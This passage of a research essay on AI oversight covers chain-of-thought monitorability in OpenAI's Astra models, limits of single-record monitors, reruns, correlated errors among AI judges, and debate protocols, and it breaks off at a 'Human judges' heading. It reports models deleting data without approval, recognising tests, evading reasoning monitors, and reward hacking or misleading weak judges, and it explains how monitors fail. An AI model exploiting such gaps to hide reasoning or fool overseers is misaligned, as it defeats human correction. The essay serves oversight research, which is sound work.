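OpenAI released Astra anyway because its results on alignment tests had improved. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times.

A monitor produced these counts, and it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's faults than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. To explain the whole difference, its recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for GPT-5.6 Sol (34/73 is 47%). That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions like deleting data, especially since Astra scored higher when monitors saw only its actions. Missed faults more plausibly explain some of the apparent improvement than all of it.

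OpenAI also considered whether Astra behaved well because it recognised the tests. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check also relies on the chain of thought, so it can't detect suspicions that Astra never wrote down.

Outside testers may see even less of a model's reasoning. AISI planned to monitor its cybersecurity evaluations using summaries of Astra's reasoning, but found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated runs.

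### Computation that never becomes text

Earlier in the week of Astra's release, OpenAI's critics found another reason to expect less written reasoning when The Information reported that Astra used a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that such a model passes its work through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. The model passes this work along as a long list of numbers, which people can't yet read as they read a sentence.

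A rough calculation shows how this could reduce the amount of text. If a problem needs a certain number of steps in sequence, and the model takes one step per layer, then

minimum tokens written = steps needed/steps per token.

A model with 100 layers takes 100 steps per token, so it would have to write at least 250 tokens to complete 25,000 steps. If it ran half of those layers four times instead of once, it would take 250 steps per token and could finish after writing 100 tokens. Real models don't use every layer so efficiently, but repeating layers would still reduce how much they need to write. Adding layers also increases the steps per token, so a larger ordinary model may need to write less too.

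Kahn reports that studies have found looped designs can match ordinary models while using 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer under pressure to cut its customers' bills therefore has a reason to choose a looped design, even though it may leave monitors with less written reasoning to read.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues argued that the report had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki accepted that models' reasoning could become harder to read, but for reasons that didn't depend on such design changes. OpenAI similarly writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

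Some critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened in the Hugging Face incident. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability.

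Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that three members of OpenAI's safety staff had been raising concerns about whether its models' reasoning would stay legible before the company dismissed them around the start of October. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns.

### Evidence from November 2026

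OpenAI published a fuller study of the causes on 10 November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes, both as proxies for monitorability.

They found that models were better at reasoning without writing when their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and developers have steadily lowered it by using more training compute. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

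Pachocki and colleagues call the proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia's report on the study adds that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. This result agrees with *The First Few Tokens Matter* and is a good reason not to assume that an increase in control reduces safety by the same amount.

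The study also complicates OpenAI's reply to its critics. Pachocki may have been right that monitoring would get harder even without looping, because lower perplexity has a similar effect. But the choice of architecture still matters for future models if some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, since OpenAI found that Astra's increased control was correlated with that ability.

A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but thezvi expects that monitoring reasoning alone will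 soon have little value in the cases where it matters.

In September, OpenAI had promised not to let its ability to monitor its models decline further beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to show that their good behaviour carried over to new situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

### How the two effects combine

The OpenAI results from 2025 and 2026 are compatible. Extra compute made monitors better at using the evidence in front of them, while larger and more heavily trained models began to leave less evidence. A simple formula combines the two. Let *v* be the share of faults that a model reveals in its reasoning. If the monitor catches a share *p* of those and a share *q* of the rest from actions alone, then

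recall = *v* × *p* + (1 − *v*) × *q*.

In the illustrative figures below, more compute raises *p* but leaves *q* unchanged. This exaggerates OpenAI's finding that extra compute helps a monitor less when it can't read the model's reasoning.

| Overseen system | Monitor | Faults revealed in reasoning (*v*) | Share of those caught (*p*) | Share of the rest caught (*q*) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
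| Old | Little compute | 90% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Old | More compute | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| New | More compute | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| New | Perfect reader | 60% | 100% | 30% | 72% |

Extra compute raises the monitor's recall on the old system from 66% to 84%. The new system reveals fewer of its faults in its reasoning, which cancels the whole gain. Even a monitor that understood all of the new system's reasoning would catch only 72% of its faults, because the reasoning doesn't reveal 40% of them and the monitor would have to find those from actions alone.

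More revealing actions can make up for some of the loss. In the third row, raising *q* from 30% to 45% would bring recall back to 72%. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when monitors saw only its actions but lower when they saw everything, so the clearer actions evidently weren't enough to offset the loss.

A developer facing the 72% ceiling would do better to raise *v* than to buy a stronger monitor. It could run a smaller model that writes more, limit how much computation its models do between words, or look for evidence in their activations, which OpenAI is investigating. The smaller model is the option OpenAI has tested, and in the earlier example it multiplied the compute used by two and a half. Most of that compute would go to making the overseen system write more, and the rest to having the monitor read it.

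## What a stronger overseer still misses: absent evidence and shared errors

In the last example, a monitor that understood everything it read still missed 28% of the new system's faults, because neither the system's reasoning nor its actions revealed them. Adding a second monitor may not help much if the two learned from similar data in similar ways, because they may miss the same faults.

### A ceiling for any monitor that sees one record

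Suppose an AI assistant serves many customers, and a bug occasionally makes it give one customer another's details. A monitor reads the reply "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." The sentence looks the same whether the address belongs to this customer or another, so the monitor can't tell, however long it analyzes the reply.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any monitor could do in such cases. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty records a monitor flags and the share of clean records it leaves alone. In terms of recall and the false-positive rate,

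balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (recall − false-positive rate)/2.

Guessing gives 50%. How far above that a monitor can get depends on how much clean and faulty records differ. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance, or TV, which here is the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate that any rule for flagging records could achieve. It is 0 if clean and faulty records look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. Therefore

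balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

The inequality is a standard statistical result and applies to every monitor, however capable.

If TV is 0.3, no monitor can exceed 65% balanced accuracy. For example, 30% of the leaks might give the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of an address, while the other 70% give a plausible address. The best monitor flags the obvious leaks and approves everything else, so its recall is 30%, its false-positive rate is zero and its balanced accuracy is 65%. If it also flagged half the plausible addresses, its recall would rise to 65%, but it would flag half the clean records too, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 57.5%.

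A monitor at this ceiling can still be useful, since every alarm it raises is real. But it misses 70% of the leaks, and a monitor with a thousand times the compute would miss them too. The overseen system can also lower the ceiling by leaving less evidence, as when GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning.

Several of the faults that most worry AI developers are hard to see in a single record of a model's behavior. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or change its verdict to please the user. Each is a difference between what the model did and what it would have done in other circumstances, which a single record doesn't show.

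### Why monitors fall short of perfect accuracy

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% accuracy into three parts. The irreducible part is the gap between the ceiling and 100%. The knowledge part is accuracy the monitor loses because it lacks a fact that would distinguish the records, such as which addresses exist. The utilisation part is accuracy it loses by failing to use the knowledge and evidence it has.

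If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.8, no monitor can score above 90%. Suppose a monitor scores 60%, and the best possible score with its knowledge is 75%. Of its 40-point shortfall from a perfect score, 10 points are irreducible, 15 come from missing knowledge, and 15 come from failing to use the knowledge it has. More training compute could reduce the knowledge part, and more training or inference compute might reduce the utilisation part, but neither affects the irreducible 10 points.

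To measure utilisation, Xu built 40 small tests in which a user asks an assistant for a personal detail and the assistant states a value. At a TV of zero, a coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values was the user's own, so nothing in the record indicated which it was. Xu then raised TV by increasing the share of leaks that showed a value from a different field, such as a blood type in place of an address.

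Nine models acted as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of zero they scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that compared each value with a list of valid ones scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though with nine models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

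Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was zero, the models stayed at about 50% even with the instruction, as the inequality requires. Xu concludes that the models fell short mostly because they lacked a procedure, not capability, but can't explain the remaining 16 points.

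That conclusion is less secure than the ceiling. When giving only a verdict, the monitors could write at most 40 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, and they were asked only whether the reply was safe to release. A current reasoning model might identify the missing check without being told to look for it, and inference compute would then close much of the gap. The work is also a single-author preprint that tested a narrow task, using models that were already old when it appeared in September 2026. These limitations don't affect the inequality, which doesn't depend on the experiment.

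### Paying for a second run

An overseer can raise the limit on what it can detect by getting more evidence. In the address example, it could rerun the request with a different customer's data in the suspected source of the leak. If the address in the output changes, the original address came from someone else's data.

The second run has to be real. When Xu asked monitors to imagine a second run and compare the results, they scored 50.4%, no better than with a single record. The imagined value matched the true one only 1.2% of the time, partly because the monitors usually repeated the value they had already seen. A real second run raised their score to 65.8%, and also telling them how to compare the two runs raised it to 90.0%.

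More runs help because a leak goes undetected when every run happens to show the same value. Each field had four possible values, so if every run draws one at random from another customer's data, the probability of this is 1/4^(*k* − 1) for *k* runs. With two runs it is 25%, so recall is 75% and, with no false alarms, balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Xu's results were close to these predictions even when the assistant reworded its replies, as long as monitors compared only the stated value. The table's figures for extra compute count the original reply as one of the runs.

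| Runs | Extra compute for the overseen system | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 300% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 700% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% looks small beside these figures. A light check that chooses which work to rerun can't always reduce the compute needed, because it also has only one record to work from. When clean and faulty records look alike, its choices are no better than random. Running a random 3% of the work four times instead of once would add 9% to compute use and catch about 3% of the leaks. A developer would do better to choose by what is at stake, for instance rerunning every request that touches medical records.

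Detecting leaks by rerunning is harder when outputs also vary for harmless reasons. If an assistant words every reply differently, an overseer that flags any difference will flag every reply. Comparing only the requested value avoids this but misses leaks elsewhere in the reply. With two runs to compare, Xu's monitors caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested value but only 1.4% of those in a detail mentioned in passing. When Xu told them to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing details but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

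Some faults change only how often a model does something. For example, it might write insecure code slightly more often when it thinks nobody will review it. Xu shows that the number of runs needed in each condition grows with the inverse square of the difference in rates, so detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), an overseer would need about 390 runs in each condition to tell a rate of 50% from one of 60%, and about 39,000 to tell 50% from 51%. Cheaper compute lets overseers run more of these tests, but detecting small differences will stay expensive for a long time.

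Rerunning also requires an environment that the overseer can reset. An agent that has emailed a supplier or deleted a database can't simply repeat the action, so the overseer needs a convincing simulation. Xu points out that a system that recognises the rerun as a test could behave well until it ends.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

Xu also describes two overseers missing the same flaw. Before running an earlier version of the experiment, Xu asked two frontier models whether any of the 40 tests gave a clue to the right answer. Both approved all 40. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the question. The models' agreement had looked like confirmation, but the second model had caught nothing that the first missed. Fixing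 the flaw overturned several of Xu's findings.

The value of a second checker depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first one's. If each misses a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9).

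| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |

An independent second checker reduces misses tenfold in the middle column and a hundredfold in the last. If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second checker only about halves them in either column, however good the checkers are.

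More capable checkers can therefore make a worse pair. Suppose better training cuts each checker's miss rate from 10% to 5% but raises the correlation between their misses from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of faults that both miss then rises from 2.8% to 3.1%.

Every step of a nested chain has to succeed, but when two checkers review the same work, only one of them has to, so the developer wants them to fail in different cases.

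### Shared errors and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are and whether that similarity affects their judgement of one another. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

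similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. A similarity of zero means they agree only as often as independent models would. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. If two models narrowly prefer different answers to a two-option question, their observed agreement is about one half rather than zero.

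Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

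Such scores may come from shared errors rather than favoritism toward related models. If a judge shares a misconception with the model it is judging, it will mark the resulting wrong answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer will mark the right one as wrong. An overseer checking a much stronger system would therefore flag good work as faulty as well as miss real faults.

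Two studies found that more capable models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate pairs agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

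Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

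These results don't establish that capability causes errors to converge. An imperfect answer key would produce some of the same pattern, because every accurate model would appear to make the same mistake wherever the key was wrong. If the key were wrong on 4% of the pairs, two judges with 92% measured accuracy and independent errors would have an apparent error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that changing some labels hardly affected their estimate, but they tested this on weaker models, whose own errors far outnumber those in the key. Goel and colleagues also caution that they relied on multiple-choice questions, which differ from most of the work an overseer checks.

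The correlations are large enough to matter in any case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much evidence a panel of judges provides, using the formula

effective votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so their votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

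People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Panels can also do better than this. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online shopping, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together outperformed every individual judge.

### What diversity gains and what it costs

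Using overseers from different developers removes only part of the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, and those from different families 0.34. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier judges, with a correlation of 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Adding people to a panel of AI systems may therefore help even when they are less accurate than the AI systems.

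A second model can find faults that the first would miss even on rereading. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair would have found about 64% if the two models had missed errors independently. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song scored the reviews with an automatic matcher and did not check its accuracy by hand.

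Training the overseer on different data might reduce shared errors more, but developers draw on much of the same public text, and training a competitive overseer on separate material would be expensive. Repeating the training with different random choices helps little. Hossain and colleagues compared judges that differed only in this way and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough either.

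Among the pairs Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were least correlated when a frontier model was paired with a small open-weight model from 2024. The correlation was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. The next table applies these figures to a developer choosing a second checker to support a frontier model. It treats each model's error rate as both its miss rate and false-positive rate, and assumes the developer investigates anything either checker flags.

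| Second checker | Error rate | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss | Clean work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% |

Adding a weaker model leaves fewer faults undetected because it misses different ones from the stronger model, but it also produces more false alarms, which would soon overwhelm the developer's reviewers. A panel that votes gives fewer false alarms, but its weaker members may outvote stronger ones that are right. On the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three frontier models from different developers was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six frontier and five small models. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety questions, where the frontier models were much less accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

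If a developer keeps an older trusted model as its monitor, the model's age may make its errors more independent of the flagship's, but it also makes the monitor less able to recognise faults. Replacing it with a newer model should improve accuracy but could make the errors less independent. The developer would have to measure both accuracy and independence, because the accuracy of each checker alone doesn't determine how many faults two checkers will both miss.

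Using different methods may reduce correlation without requiring the developer to choose a weaker model. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes four agents that each look for a different kind of bug. Their findings had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25, and together they caught 76.1% of the bugs in a small test of 99 code samples.

A checker doesn't have to be a language model. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model looked for contradictions between a chip's specification and records of simulations that the design had already passed. It wrote each suspicion as a precise claim, which formal verification software then had to confirm by analyzing the design mathematically. The software confirmed 41 bugs that existing checks had missed, and the model's search raised no false alarms on the unmodified designs. The software is unlikely to share the model's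 misconceptions about the design, but it can test only the claims the model gives it, and writing those claims was the weakest step.

Even a varied set of checkers may rely on the same specification of what the system should do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that combining models makes software more reliable, but less than half as much as it would if their errors were independent, and argues that no such combination corrects a faulty specification. If the specification for a payment system never says that refunds need approval, every checker that relies on it may pass code that lets anyone issue a refund.

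## Tasks in which checking is easier than doing

In most cases so far, the overseer needed roughly the same skills as the system it checked, so falling behind in ability made it a worse overseer. But for some tasks a correct answer is far easier to check than to find, so an overseer can check a system much more capable than itself.

The standard example is factoring. The number 1,022,117 is the product of 1,009 and 1,013. Finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 169 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. For the product of two 20-digit primes, the same search takes more than 10^17 divisions, but checking the answer by hand takes only about 400 single-digit multiplications. Mathematicians know faster ways to factor, but none is practical for the largest numbers used in cryptography.

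An overseer that can multiply will catch every wrong factorisation, however capable the model that produced it. In the Elo model, the overseen system's slope is zero, because more compute helps it find factors but doesn't help it get wrong ones past the overseer.

### Proofs that software can check

Some mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to produce. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and software then checks whether each step follows from the ones before. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which the company said resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Quartz (2026) reported that the results came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. None of the Lean proofs contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

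A mathematician who completely distrusts a model can still rely on its proof if Lean has verified it, after checking that the statement in Lean means what it should. If the Lean version of a conjecture leaves out a condition, the proof may be valid but prove the wrong thing. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the argument.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had released results that were much harder to check. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by leading experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. Extra compute can run more Lean checks, but it doesn't increase the number of experts available to review such proofs.

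### Debate before a weaker judge

Most work resembles the February proofs in that no software can settle whether it is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable models argue about such work in front of a weaker judge. Engels and colleagues later used this format for one of their games. Each model wins by convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

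Suppose someone asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

If debate works, it would appeal to a developer whose overseers are falling behind, because the critic can be a copy of the system being overseen. Compute that strengthens the system then strengthens its critic too.

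Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how hard a problem a weak judge might be able to decide. A *polynomial-time* judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. *PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play, even if there are too many possible games to play through.

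| Statements in the debate | The answer is yes if | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P, those solvable in polynomial time |
| One, by Alice | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge | NP, those with answers checkable in polynomial time |
| Two | Alice has a statement that Bob can't refute | One level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the problem | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

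"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

A debate can let a judge check a count of primes without doing the count. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks that half, Alice splits its count in the same way, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. A range a thousand times as large would add only about ten rounds.

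*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) goes further in reducing the judge's work, which matters when the judge is a person. It proves that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, and some beyond it, by consulting a number of places in the debate that grows only logarithmically with the problem's length.

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". The results assume optimal play, which is a very strong assumption because Bob can't tell which half Alice miscounted unless he knows the right count himself. The judge also has to decide the final point correctly, which is easy if the question is whether a number is prime but may not be if it is whether a contract is fair.

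### Two repairs and their assumptions

The original theorem puts no limit on the debaters' compute. Real models have limited compute, so a dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need centuries to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more compute than the task itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited compute. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

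Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look only at that study, not at her other decisions, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be reliable on average. The result also can't be too sensitive to small changes in the judgements. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can shift the final answer's probability by *K* points, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*².

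Writing out every step of a large project would take a lot of work. A debate that examines one part at a time, like the one about primes, avoids this but allows what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without revealing them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. So although an overseer can easily check factors that a model produces, a dishonest model has the advantage when it only has to deny that they exist.

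*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she makes four claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points and she gains little. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his error falls to about 6 points.

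Bob needs more compute than Alice for this. The theorem's bound on his compute includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 128 for two claims, 16,384 for four and more than ten billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to break her argument into very few pieces at a time.

The honest Alice has to be able to answer every question her argument raises, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong and are discarded, most of the rest still find that it works. A long chain of reasoning in which every link must hold is much less stable. If Alice has no stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects the conclusion, which is a reasonable way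 for an overseer to fail but would lose a developer some good work.

The history of these two papers illustrates the value of formal proof. An early version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected it. The 2023 paper's theorem about uncertain human judgements has a Lean proof with slightly different constants, and readers who are unsure are told to trust the Lean ones.

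### Whether debate helps real judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found much weaker effects on tasks where the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gain came from debaters supplying missing evidence rather than helping the judge check an answer.

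They tested debate without hidden evidence on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

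| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |

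The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs gained, since the first and third had almost the same gap on the same problems and only the first benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. This hypothesis is promising, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

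Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers they rejected. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique, which takes much less inference compute than a full debate.

#### Training against a weak judge

Judging well is harder when a model trains on the judge's verdicts, because the model has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they didn't update, judged the solutions and supplied the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the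 judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
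| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one. The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

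They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned to exploit the judge sooner, but letting the solver rebut the critic made up for most of the loss. Rebuttals may therefore be worth their compute in training, at least when the judge is very weak, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. It also needed a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, the critic soon won on almost all the problems, whether or not the solutions were right. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the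 critic learned to mislead the judge.

Extra training compute can strengthen the critic without strengthening oversight. What the critic learns depends on whether pointing out real errors is the easiest way to win the debate, and a fixed judge may become less able to ensure this as the debaters improve.

#### Human judges

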